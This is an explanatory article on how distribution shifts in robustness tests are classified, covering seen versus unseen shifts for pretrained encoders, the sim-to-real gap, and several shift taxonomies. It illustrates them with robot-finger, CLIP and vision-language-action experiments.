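# Classifying distribution shifts in robustness tests: object appearance, shifts unseen by the encoder, and the sim-to-real gap

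## Distribution shifts and two-stage learned systems

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced a learned system's training data and those that produce its test data. A robustness test introduces such a difference on purpose and measures how well the system still works. Many current systems have two parts, trained at different times on different data. A large network turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a smaller model uses those numbers to do a task. A change in test conditions can be new to the smaller model alone or to both parts, and the same score means different things in these two cases.

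### The robot finger and the cube

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) studied a system of this kind that controls a robot finger, in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. The finger has three joints and works in a bowl-shaped arena that holds a cube. In one task it must reach the cube, and in a harder one it must push the cube to a goal position. At each time step, the first network converts a camera image of the scene into ten numbers. The second network takes these numbers, the current joint angles and velocities, and (in the pushing task) the goal position, and outputs a three-number command for the finger.

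The second network learned by trial and error in a simulator, with a reward for progress on the task (reinforcement learning). It practised with cubes of four colours, while the first network had learned earlier from simulated images with eight colours. An object appearance shift is a change in an object's colour, texture or shape that leaves the task the same. One example is a cube of a colour that the second network never practised with. A cube in the same place still requires the same movement, but the pixels change, the ten numbers may change with them, and the second network may receive input unlike anything in its training.

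The first network is called the encoder, and the ten numbers it outputs are the representation. Any model that learns to use the representation is a downstream model. Here it is a policy, a model that chooses actions; in other systems it is a classifier or a predictor. A factor of variation is a property of the scene that an experimenter can set separately. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues made the images for training the encoder. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), their paper, lists seven factors: the three joint angles, the two coordinates of the cube's position, its rotation and its colour. They allowed 30 values for each angle and coordinate, 10 for rotation and 12 for hue. That gives about 2.9 billion combinations, but only about 1.5 billion are physically possible, because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. Their million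 simulated images cover about 0.065 per cent of the possible scenes. Almost every test scene therefore has no exact match in the training images, so a distribution shift has to mean more than the lack of an exact match.

### How an encoder learns

The finger's encoder is one half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that can learn from images without labels. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and a second network, the decoder, redraws the image from them. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, the difference between the original image and the redrawn one. The narrow middle, or bottleneck, does the useful work. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels holds 49,152 values, which ten numbers cannot carry in full, so the error falls only if those ten numbers capture what varies from image to image, such as where the cube lies. Half of the encoders that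 Träuble and colleagues trained are of a type called β-VAE, which outputs a mean and a spread for each of the ten numbers. Its training minimises

reconstruction error + β × KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

where x is the image, z the representation, q(z|x) the range of representations that the encoder assigns to that image, and p(z) a fixed bell-shaped distribution that is the same for all images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. The second term acts as a charge on detail: the more the representation depends on the image, the higher the cost. Raising β tightens the bottleneck, and factors that alter few pixels tend to drop out first. Dittadi (2023), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, reports that some models with β = 4 lost the cube's rotation and drew a cylinder, in effect a cube averaged over all its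 rotations. No policy can recover the rotation from such a representation, however well it trains.

Image-text models learn from captions instead. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the best-known early example, CLIP, on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs (32,768 for CLIP) and computes the similarity of every image to every text as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. To match images to captions, the image encoder has to detect what captions describe, such as kinds of object, scenes and written words. The objective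 does not reward it for locating a cube to the nearest centimetre. A trained CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without further training on the new task. The user writes out the class names, the text encoder turns them into vectors, and the program picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. An engineer can also build a downstream model on the image encoder alone.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

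An encoder can be frozen, with its weights fixed while the downstream model trains (as in the robot finger), or fine-tuned, so that it keeps learning along with the downstream model. Both are common in vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that start from an image-text model and learn to output motor commands from a camera image and a written instruction. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) lists SmolVLA among the many models that freeze the vision encoder, and raises the concern that a frozen encoder misses details the actions depend on, such as the precise location of each object.

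Experiments support the worry in some models and contradict it in others. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned a range of image-text models into robot policies and tested them on tabletop tasks in a simulator called SimplerEnv. Freezing the vision encoder cut the success rate from 48 to 24 per cent for a policy built on Qwen2.5VL-3B, and from 55 to 13 per cent for one built on Paligemma-1. One possible explanation is that encoders trained on web photographs work poorly on simulated images. To test this, Zhang and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3VL-4B, to predict robot actions from real photographs, then froze its vision encoder and trained the policy as before. Success rose from 28 to 46 per cent when the encoder had been trained in the first step, but did not improve when it had been frozen in that step too. The encoder cannot have learned what simulated images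 look like from real photographs, so most of the gain probably came from information about control. Some of it may have come from familiarity with tabletop scenes, which the photographs also showed.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, got the opposite result in the same simulator with a different model, MiniVLA-OFT, which has two vision encoders. Freezing both encoders raised average success from 13.5 to 20 per cent on the training tasks, and from 9 to 15 per cent on versions with altered visuals or new objects. Freezing only one raised success further, to about 31 per cent on the training tasks and 30 to 34 per cent on the altered ones. On a second benchmark, LIBERO, success on new tasks stayed below 5 per cent whichever parts they froze, so those results are weak evidence either way. The two studies used different models, and the second started from a low baseline, so neither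 supports a general rule. The advantage of freezing one encoder and training the other is consistent with a design proposed in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025), which runs a frozen copy of the encoder beside a fine-tuned copy and joins their outputs.

Fine-tuning also makes it harder to say what is new to the encoder, because it adds the downstream training data to the data the encoder has been trained on and can overwrite part of what the encoder learned before. The fine-tuned encoder may therefore handle a colour poorly even if that colour appeared in its original training images.

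### Out-of-distribution for which training set?

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a probability distribution, which specifies how often each kind of example turns up. P_train(X, Y) is the distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y in training, and P_test(X, Y) is the distribution at test time. Standard theory assumes that the two are equal and that every example is drawn independently. A test that meets this assumption is in-distribution, even if every image in it is new. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) defines the out-of-distribution (OOD) case as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). The literature calls a difference in the inputs covariate shift, a difference in the answers label shift, and a difference in the relation between them concept shift.

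Taken literally, the inequality is too broad. It covers both a cube one shade darker and a photograph of a different robot in a different building. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise this definition and warn that ambiguous use of "out-of-distribution" can make people think progress is more general than it is. They offer researchers a template for stating the scope of the shift they study. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, also calls for defining the distribution to suit the application.

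A two-stage system has at least two training distributions, so the inequality is incomplete unless we specify which one P_train refers to. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability falls below a chosen threshold. In the paper's language-model example, a coding request in an unusual format may be ordinary for the pretraining text but unfamiliar relative to the instruction-and-response pairs of the next training stage. If the model fails on that request, the problem is in following instructions rather than missing knowledge, so it needs a different remedy.

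The cube makes the same point. Suppose that the encoder learned from simulated images of red cubes and blue cubes, and that the policy practised only with red ones. (The colours are illustrative. Dittadi and colleagues explain their tests with a similar example, but the eight hues in their encoder's training set included purples and left out pure blue.)

- A blue cube is out-of-distribution for the policy and in-distribution for the encoder. This is a seen shift, "seen" meaning only that the encoder's training data contained the condition.
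- A purple cube is out-of-distribution for both, an unseen shift.
- A real photograph of a red cube is also new to both, although red was in both training sets, because the lighting, the camera noise and the look of every surface have changed at once. Träuble and colleagues count it as out-of-distribution for the encoder for this reason.

For the finger, anyone can look up which colours each stage trained on. This is seldom possible for web-trained encoders because many developers disclose their pretraining data only in part or not at all, as Wang and colleagues point out. What is common in the world is also a poor guide to what an encoder has seen. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is among the easiest standard tests in machine learning, yet zero-shot CLIP classified only 88 per cent of it correctly, less than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched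 CLIP's training data for similar images and found almost none. They call it naive to hope that a large and varied enough training set will make all data in-distribution.

### What a good or bad score supports

The encoder was trained on blue cubes but the policy was not, so a good score when the finger is tested with the blue cube is evidence that the policy tolerates representations it was not trained on. It is not evidence about how the encoder behaves in new conditions. A bad score points first to the policy, though the encoder may contribute. If the representation mixes colour and position in the same numbers, a change of colour also changes the numbers the policy uses to locate the cube. Dittadi and colleagues found evidence of this with small predictors trained to read the scene's factors from the representation. On colours that the encoder had trained on but the predictors had not,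 errors tended to be smaller when the representation kept the factors in separate numbers.

Success with the purple cube is stronger evidence. The encoder must have produced usable numbers for a colour missing from its training images, and the policy must have used them, although success with one purple cube is little evidence that the system can handle green cubes or spheres. If the system fails, the success rate alone cannot distinguish between two explanations. The encoder may have got the cube's position wrong, much as Dittadi notes that unseen lighting may make the representation inaccurate about other things in the image. Or the representation may be sound and the policy may still have mishandled it.

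A good score on the real robot has the most practical value because it bears directly on the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a system trained in simulation moves to real equipment. A bad score is the hardest to interpret because the image has changed in many ways and the motors and friction also differ from the simulated ones. The finger can therefore miss even if both networks work correctly.

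Träuble and colleagues found that policies with higher reward in training also tended to earn higher reward on colours that the encoder had trained on, but they found no such correlation for colours new to the encoder. A developer who picks the policy with the best training score therefore has some reason to expect it to do well with blue cubes, but hardly any reason to expect the same with purple ones.

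A good score on an apparently new condition may not show robustness to unseen shifts if the encoder was trained on web data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. For example, purple cubes may be absent from a robot's training data but present among the 400 million web images used to train its encoder, in which case the tester mistakes a seen shift for an unseen one. Dittadi notes that wider training sets make it harder to devise a meaningfully new test, and that apparently strong generalisation may be a complex form of interpolation between training examples.

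## Ways to classify a distribution shift

The terms "seen" and "unseen" specify which training data lacked a condition, but not what the condition is. Replacing the cube with a sphere and replacing the simulated camera with a real one are both unseen shifts for the robot finger, though they have little else in common. Researchers also classify shifts by which probability changed, which part of the robot's interaction with its surroundings changed, and which input or output the change disturbs. Two shifts can have the same label in one scheme and different labels in another.

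### Which probability changed

The statistical scheme starts from the joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y, which has two factorisations:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(y|x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of an input given the answer. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected the competing definitions then in use and proposed a standard set, in which one factor changes and the other stays fixed.

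- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. A new cube colour is an example, since it alters the images but not the correct movements.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. An example is a classifier that reports which half of the arena holds the cube, if the cube lies on the left in half of the training images and in 80 per cent of the test images.
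- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of tests on language models, give the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which can be a complaint about software and praise for mascara.

The direction of cause and effect determines which factor stays fixed. In medical diagnosis the disease causes the symptoms, so when the disease becomes more common, P(symptom|disease) stays the same but P(disease|symptom) changes. Suppose 50 per cent of patients with flu have a fever and 10 per cent of other patients do. If 10 per cent of all patients have flu, the probability that a patient with a fever has flu is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.09), or 36 per cent. If 30 per cent have flu, the probability is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07), or 68 per cent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore reserve label shift for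 problems in which the answer causes the input, and covariate shift for problems in which the input determines the answer, as a card holder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud.

Real shifts often change both factors. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this case impossible to solve. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses one form of it, in which a covariate shift and a label shift occur in succession. The paper also notes criticism that assuming only one of these shifts is insufficient for common tasks.

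How a shift is classified also depends on what the downstream model has to output. A blue cube is a covariate shift for a policy that pushes the cube. But if the model is a classifier that names the cube's colour and has learned only "red" and "green", the blue cube belongs to a new class. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the appearance of new classes semantic shift.

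Concept shift is harder to define when the test inputs are entirely new. If the policy never trained with a blue cube, its training data contain no action for an image of one, so P_train(y|x) has no definite value for such images. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that averaging the change in P(y|x) over such inputs gives an arbitrary result. The claim that a new colour leaves the task unchanged therefore depends on knowledge of the task, because more data from the old conditions cannot confirm it.

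Chen and Xia replace the old measure with one that compares pairs of inputs. A method called entropic optimal transport matches training inputs to test inputs so as to keep the distances between them small. The concept shift is then the average difference in answers over the matched pairs:

E over (x_S, x_T) ~ γ* of W₁( P_S(Y|x_S), P_T(Y|x_T) )

Here S stands for the training conditions, T for the test conditions, γ* for the matching, and W₁ for the distance between two distributions of answers. The measured concept shift is close to zero if the matching mostly pairs blue cubes with red cubes in the same place, but large if it pairs them with red cubes elsewhere. The result therefore depends on how the experimenter defines distance between images.

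The inputs in this theory can be raw data or the output of an encoder, and for a two-stage system that choice can change how a shift is classified. Suppose the finger's encoder outputs the same ten numbers for a blue cube on the left as for a red cube on the right. The new colour is a covariate shift in the pixels, but it is a concept shift for the policy, which receives only the ten numbers, because the same input now requires a different movement. Practice with both colours would not solve the problem, since the policy could not distinguish the two scenes.

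Readers have to check each paper's definitions because the same name can refer to different shifts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "label shift" for a change in P(y), as above, but Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in P(y|x), which most others call concept shift. "Semantic shift" has even more meanings. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in P(Y), which also covers familiar classes in new proportions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use it to cover both label shift and concept shift. For reinforcement learning, they also use it for a change in how the environment behaves, such as a change in the friction of a car's tyres.

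### Which part of the interaction changed

A robot's actions affect what it sees next, and a list of inputs and answers does not capture this. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one step of interaction with five variables: the state of the world s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. Their joint distribution is

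p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s, o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′)

Each factor corresponds to one component that can change.

- Initial state: the scene at the start of an attempt, including where the cube lies and what colour it is.
- Observation mechanism: how the state becomes an image, which depends on the camera's position, resolution and noise.
- Policy implementation: how the hardware runs the trained policy, for instance with rounded numbers.
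- Transition dynamics: what an action does to the world, which depends on mass and friction.
- Reward mechanism: how the system scores an outcome.

Wibowo and colleagues classify a shift by which of these components changes and when. The change can occur between training and evaluation, as in the finger tests, during interaction while the system is still learning, or at both times. The paper classifies 11 earlier studies this way. None of them tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation, but the studies were chosen as examples.

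Wibowo and colleagues put the cube's colour under the initial state, not observation, because it is a property of the scene and stays fixed throughout an attempt. They put a light that moves during the attempt under transition dynamics. Hodge and colleagues would count a switch from day to night as a "sensory" shift, which changes observations but not dynamics. The factorisation alone does not determine which category such changes belong to. For example, if the cube's mass were listed as a property of the state, a heavier cube would be an initial-state shift instead of a change in dynamics.

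The scheme also requires the experimenter to know what changed. Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which observations alone do not reveal it. A robot starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera mirrors the image. The robot still observes "left" 70 per cent of the time, although two components have changed. The change can be detected only when the robot moves, because its motion appears mirrored.

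Jaziri and colleagues found a similar limit in programs that flag unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as the familiar data, they tested standard detectors on flipped images, handwritten digits, butterflies and other shifted inputs. The detectors separated familiar from shifted images well, but their scores for different kinds of shift overlapped heavily. Jaziri and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, different test distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of any single score. Their method takes many measurements of each image and can classify the kind of shift as well as detect it. For most tests, though, the label for the kind of shift has to come from a record of how the test was built.

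### Whether results carry over between components

Wibowo and colleagues argue that the component matters because methods rank differently depending on it. Part of their evidence comes from RL-ViGen, a benchmark that trains policies on images and tests them under altered visuals without further training. The table shows what share of their training success rate five methods lost on simulated robot hand tasks at the benchmark's harder setting.

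| Method | New colours and textures (initial state) | Moving background and lights (transition dynamics) | New camera view (observation mechanism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 30% | 35% | 81% |
| SRM | 45% | 49% | 81% |
| SVEA | 55% | 61% | 81% |
| SGQN | 64% | 64% | 43% |
| VRL3 | 100% | 99% | 76% |

PIE-G kept the most of its performance under new colours and the least under a new camera view, where SGQN did far better than the rest. The performance losses are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training success rates off published graphs.

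They also ran their own experiment with three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, in a 30 × 30 grid where an agent has to reach a target. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one component and let learning continue. They scored each algorithm from 0 to 1 on its success and its speed of recovery. When the obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.84 and PPO 0.39. When the agent's view shifted by one cell along each axis, PPO scored 0.73 and DQN 0.53. PPO's lead on the shifted view is notable because before the change it succeeded in only 73 per cent of episodes, compared with about 96 per cent for DQN. Each score is an average of only five runs, which varied widely, so many of the smaller differences may be noise.

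Wibowo and colleagues conclude from these results that robustness to a change in one component does not prove robustness to a change in another. This is correct, and PIE-G is a clear example, but results for one component can still be informative about the others. In the table above, the five methods have the same order for new colours as for moving backgrounds, and no method's two losses differ by more than six percentage points. A tester who had tried only new colours could therefore have predicted the results for moving backgrounds. At the benchmark's easier setting the match is looser, with differences of up to 16 points.

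Shifts in the same component can affect performance very differently. In the driving simulator CARLA, new weather and new road layouts both count as changes to the initial state, but SVEA's score rose by about 8 per cent in the mildest new weather and fell by 96 per cent on the new roads. Wibowo and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the specific change they tested as well as the component.

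A shift's effect on the image may be a better guide than the component that changed. New colours and moving backgrounds leave the hand and the object in the same place in the image, whereas a new camera view moves both. Results from a few methods on one benchmark cannot establish this, but evidence from real robots also supports it.

### Which input or output changed

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies shifts for policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its taxonomy, STAR-Gen, starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classifies an altered version by how it differs from that task.

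- The alteration is visual if the distribution of initial images changes.
- It is semantic if the instruction changes, which gives "semantic" yet another meaning.
- It is behavioural if an expert would have to act differently.

A change can be visual, semantic, behavioural or any combination of these, which gives seven possible categories. Replacing a red cube with a blue one is a visual change if the instruction is "push the cube". If the instruction is "push the red cube", the wording has to change too, which makes the shift both visual and semantic. Making the cube heavier is a purely behavioural change, because its weight can't be determined from the image or the instruction. Gao and colleagues list 22 narrower axes within these categories, such as camera viewpoint, object shape and rephrased instructions. Simulated benchmarks such as Colosseum cover some of these axes.

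For their main test, Gao and colleagues rebuilt a toy-kitchen sink scene from Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. They further trained three vision-language-action models (OpenVLA, MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0) on 10 or 50 demonstrations per base task. They then ran 885 trials on four base tasks and 55 alterations of them, covering 13 of the 22 axes. The models performed poorly on most axes, including on most semantic changes, even though all three are built on language models. The π0 reimplementation generally did best.

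Further trials compared versions of the same models. A much larger set of robot data raised OpenVLA's mean success on visual-and-behavioural changes from 22 to 48 per cent, but did not significantly improve it on new viewpoints or object shapes. With a larger language model, success on semantic changes rose from 18 to 35 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. A separate study with a two-armed robot added 390 trials on 17 base tasks and 68 alterations. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, consistently beat the other two models in that study.

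Gao and colleagues checked whether the categories group similar problems by measuring how strongly models' success on one axis correlated with their success on another. The average correlation was 0.84 among visual axes, 0.87 among axes that are both semantic and behavioural, 0.36 among axes that are both visual and behavioural, and −0.07 among semantic axes. Between axes from different categories, it was 0.02. These averages support the grouping for two of the four categories, but they come from few models.

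The axes can differ in difficulty even when the correlation is high. The models performed better under visual changes than behavioural ones, except when the camera moved. The simulated robot-hand tests showed the same exception, which suggests that a single "visual" score can be misleading if it averages new colours with new viewpoints.

STAR-Gen also does not classify changes by whether the encoder's training data included them. Gao and colleagues define changes relative to the demonstrations from the test scene, so a plate of a new colour counts as a change regardless of what the vision encoder was trained on. They suggest that the models tolerated visual changes because of their earlier training on images and text. If so, many of these changes may have been seen shifts.

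### Between which stages of training and testing the shift lies

Hupkes and colleagues built the GenBench taxonomy for language models, but one part of it, the shift locus, applies to any system with several training stages. The shift locus is the pair of datasets between which the shift occurs, and it determines which part of the system a test can evaluate.

- Train–test: the model has one training stage, and the test data differ from it.
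- Finetune train–test: a pretrained model learns a task from further data, and the test data differ from those further data.
- Pretrain–train: the further training data differ from the pretraining data, but the final test is in-distribution for the further training. Such a test measures how useful the pretraining is for a new task.
- Pretrain–test: the tester uses the pretrained model directly, for instance by giving a language model a written question.
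- Multiple: shifts occur both between pretraining and further training and between further training and the test.

In a review of 619 experiments from 449 papers, Hupkes and colleagues found that most tested a shift between training and test data or between finetuning and test data. Comparatively few covered shifts at several stages. They used the category "assumed shift" for experiments whose authors claimed to test generalisation without checking how the test data related to the training data. The share of such experiments had grown over the previous five years, and most involved pretrained models that researchers tested directly. Hupkes and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to large, often non-public training sets that outsiders cannot compare with the test data.

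The locus is close to the distinction between seen and unseen shifts but does not replace it. In the earlier example, the encoder was trained on red and blue cubes and the policy only on red ones. Tests with a blue cube and with a purple cube both have multiple loci, because the policy's data differ from the encoder's and the test data differ from the policy's. GenBench does not record whether the test data also differ from the pretraining data, because Hupkes and colleagues found cases without such a difference to be very uncommon in language research. This omission matters for the finger, because that difference is what separates the blue cube (OOD1 in the labels of Träuble and colleagues) from the purple one (OOD2).

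### The same four changes under every scheme

The table applies each scheme to the pushing task with this encoder and policy. It assumes the instruction, if there is one, is "push the cube" and stays the same.

| Change | Probability | Part of the interaction | Input or output (STAR-Gen) | Locus (GenBench) | Seen by the encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cube colour | Covariate shift | Initial state | Visual | Multiple | Seen if blue, unseen if purple |
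| Sphere in place of the cube | Covariate shift, with concept shift if the sphere needs a different push | Initial state and transition dynamics | Visual and behavioural | Multiple | Unseen |
| Real camera | Covariate shift | Observation mechanism, plus initial state if surfaces and lighting look different | Visual | Multiple | Unseen |
| Heavier cube | Mainly concept shift | Transition dynamics | Behavioural | Multiple | No new kind of image |

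Blue and purple cubes differ only in the last column. Describing a policy as "robust to covariate shift" or "robust to visual changes" therefore does not specify whether the encoder has ever processed images like those in the test.

The last column doesn't show how much of the image a shift changes. A sphere and a real camera both count as unseen by the encoder, but the sphere changes one object while the camera can alter every pixel. The column also hardly applies to the heavier cube, which looks like any other cube in a single image. If the finger fails to push that cube, training the encoder on more varied images will not help.

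A test on the real robot combines shifts from several rows, because both the images and the transition dynamics change. Under STAR-Gen, this shift would be classed as visual and behavioural, the same label as for the sphere.

No column gives the size of a change, and sizes are hard to compare across components. Wibowo and colleagues cite results from another benchmark in which random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut a simulated runner's score by 84 per cent when it affected the observations and by 34 per cent when it affected the actions. They point out that equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances, so the figures do not prove that the runner is more vulnerable to disturbed observations than to disturbed actions.

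### Choosing a scheme

When deciding what data to collect, it is most useful to know which probability changed. Under covariate shift, the old answers are still correct, so a wider range of inputs may be enough. Concept shift makes some of the old answers wrong in the new conditions. Hupkes and colleagues describe two common remedies: retraining on the new conditions, or adding an input that indicates which conditions apply. A force sensor on the finger could provide this input. Once the policy can detect the cube's weight, a heavier cube is a new input with its own correct answer, so the concept shift becomes a covariate shift.

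An engineer looking for a fault in a simulator or robot will learn more by classifying shifts by component of the interaction, because each component corresponds to something that can be inspected, such as the camera or the physics settings. STAR-Gen suits comparisons between policies that follow instructions. Gao and colleagues advise future work to prioritise behavioural changes over purely visual ones, except for changes in viewpoint. They recommend testing semantic changes thoroughly only if users will phrase instructions freely.

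Claims about the encoder depend on whether a shift is seen or unseen, meaning whether the encoder's training data included it. If the developer has not published those data, "assumed shift" is the accurate label.

Most reports need more than one of these labels. Wibowo and colleagues recommend that testers also record the original setting, the changed setting and, where possible, the size of the change. They also recommend running the same test without the shift for comparison. For the purple cube, it would be enough to record that the cube's hue changed from red to purple, that nothing else in the scene changed, that purple was absent from the training data of both the encoder and the policy, and that there was no further training before the test.

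## Building tests the encoder has and has not seen

Dittadi and colleagues generated the robot finger's training images themselves, so they could withhold some colours from the encoder and others from only the downstream model. This let them test shifts the encoder had not seen separately from those it had. Downstream, they used small models that predicted the scene's factors from the encoder's representation. These models train quickly, and their errors show which factors they predicted wrongly.

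### The procedure

1. Train an encoder on a set of images D, then freeze it.
2. Take a subset D₁ of D, convert its images into representations, and train one predictor per factor to output that factor's true value.
3. Test the predictors on a set D₂ whose distribution differs from that of D₁, for instance because the cube has other colours.

The relation between D₂ and D determines the kind of shift:

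- OOD1, a seen shift: D₂ ⊂ D. The encoder trained on the test images, but the predictors did not.
- OOD2, an unseen shift: D₂ ∩ D = ∅, and D₂ has a different distribution from D.

OOD2 needs both conditions because two random samples from the same simulator can be disjoint without any shift between them.

For the finger, D is the set of a million simulated images with seven factors. Dittadi and colleagues picked eight of the twelve cube hues at random and included only those hues in D. They also took 1,809 photographs of the real finger from the same viewpoint and labelled all seven factors in each. D₁ contains 10,000 images and D₂ contains 5,000, except in the test on photographs. The table lists the five splits, with hues as angles on the colour wheel (red is 0°, green 120° and blue 240°).

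| Split | Colours in D₁ | Test set D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| OOD1-A | Red only | The other seven colours in D |
| OOD1-B | The four highest hues in D (210°, 270°, 300°, 330°) | The four lowest (0°, 120°, 150°, 180°) |
| OOD1-C | Every second hue in D | The hues in between |
| OOD2-A | All eight hues in D | Simulated cubes in the four hues missing from D (30°, 60°, 90°, 240°) |
| OOD2-B | All eight hues in D | Real photographs |

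Dittadi and colleagues call OOD1-B extrapolation and OOD1-C interpolation. The difference is smaller than these names suggest, because hue is circular and 330° is next to 0°. In OOD1-C, every test hue is 30° from the nearest hue in D₁. In OOD1-B, two of the four test hues are also 30° away, and the other two are 60° and 90° away.

### The transfer score

The factors have different units, so Dittadi and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1. Their transfer score is the mean absolute error on this scale, averaged over factors:

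transfer score = (1/|F|) Σ_{j∈F} (1/n) Σ_{i=1…n} |ŷ_ij − y_ij|

Here n is the number of test images, y_ij is the true value of factor j in image i, ŷ_ij is the predicted value, and F is the set of all factors except the shifted one. A lower score is better.

Including the shifted factor would make the score hard to interpret. In OOD1-A, a colour predictor would have trained on red cubes only, so it could learn to output "red" regardless of the representation. Its error would then depend on how far each test colour is from red on the scale, not on the quality of the encoder. Pushing the cube also doesn't require knowing its colour, so the test should measure whether a new colour disrupts the factors that pushing does require. Dittadi and colleagues leave colour out of the test on real photographs too, so all five scores average the same six factors.

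The following example uses the real range of each factor, but the errors are invented.

| Factor | Range | Mean error (invented) | Rescaled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper joint | 1.3 radians | 0.026 radians | 0.02 |
| Middle joint | 1.0 radian | 0.03 radians | 0.03 |
| Lower joint | 1.6 radians | 0.08 radians | 0.05 |
| Cube position, x | 22 cm | 1.1 cm | 0.05 |
| Cube position, y | 22 cm | 2.2 cm | 0.10 |
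| Cube rotation | 81° | 16.2° | 0.20 |

The rescaled errors add up to 0.45, so the transfer score is 0.45 / 6 = 0.075. Suppose the score also included colour, and the predictor output 0° for cubes whose hue was 180°. The hues run from 0° to 330°, so the colour error would be 180 / 330, or about 0.55. The score would almost double, to about 0.14, even though the other predictions had not changed.

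In this example, rotation accounts for almost half of the total, while the joint angles, which the robot's own sensors can measure, bring the average down. A tester who cares about pushing should therefore report the cube's position and rotation separately. The rescaled rotation factor can also overstate differences in appearance, because a cube of a single colour looks the same after a quarter turn. Rotations of 0° and 81° differ by only 9° in appearance but by the full 1.0 on the rescaled factor. Measuring the shorter way round the 90° cycle would correct this.

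### Results from 1,080 encoders

Dittadi and colleagues wanted to know whether disentangled representations generalise better, as many researchers then expected. A representation is disentangled if it stores factors separately. For example, one number might change only with the cube's colour and another only with its rotation. They note that the field has no precise definition of disentanglement, and researchers use several measures. A common one, DCI disentanglement, estimates how much each number contributes to predicting each factor. It reaches its maximum of 1 when each number helps predict only one factor.

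They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, with ten random starts for each of 108 settings. The settings varied the value of β, how gradually training introduced it, the length of the representation (10, 25 or 50 numbers), whether the input images contained noise, and the form of the training data. Half the encoders trained on single images, and none became disentangled. This fits an earlier mathematical result that images alone cannot determine a disentangled representation without further assumptions. The other half trained on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, and 29 per cent of them scored above 0.99. Dittadi reports that pairs that differed in two factors worked far worse.

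On seen shifts, disentanglement correlated strongly with lower transfer error when the predictors were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and mildly when they were neural networks. Dittadi and colleagues expected this difference. A decision tree examines one number at a time, so it benefits when each factor has its own number, while a neural network can learn to separate factors that share several numbers. For neural predictors, partial disentanglement made little difference, but perfect disentanglement reliably gave very low errors. They suggest this may be because the network can then rely on a single number and ignore the rest, including any that a new colour has altered.

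The paper reports one exception, in which the neural predictor had a higher error even with highly disentangled encoders and seems to have overfitted. It labels this case OOD1-C but describes it as the split with one training colour and seven test colours, which it defines elsewhere as OOD1-A. The thesis repeats the inconsistency. The label is more likely to be wrong than the description, because a predictor trained only on red cubes gets no evidence about which numbers vary with colour.

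Disentanglement mattered much less for shifts the encoder had not seen. It still correlated somewhat with the boosted trees' error on new simulated colours, but for real photographs Dittadi and colleagues call the correlation "minor at best". The claim in their abstract that disentanglement predicts out-of-distribution performance is therefore well supported only for shifts the encoder had seen. Even for those shifts, some of the benefit may come from other effects of training on pairs, because only encoders trained that way became highly disentangled.

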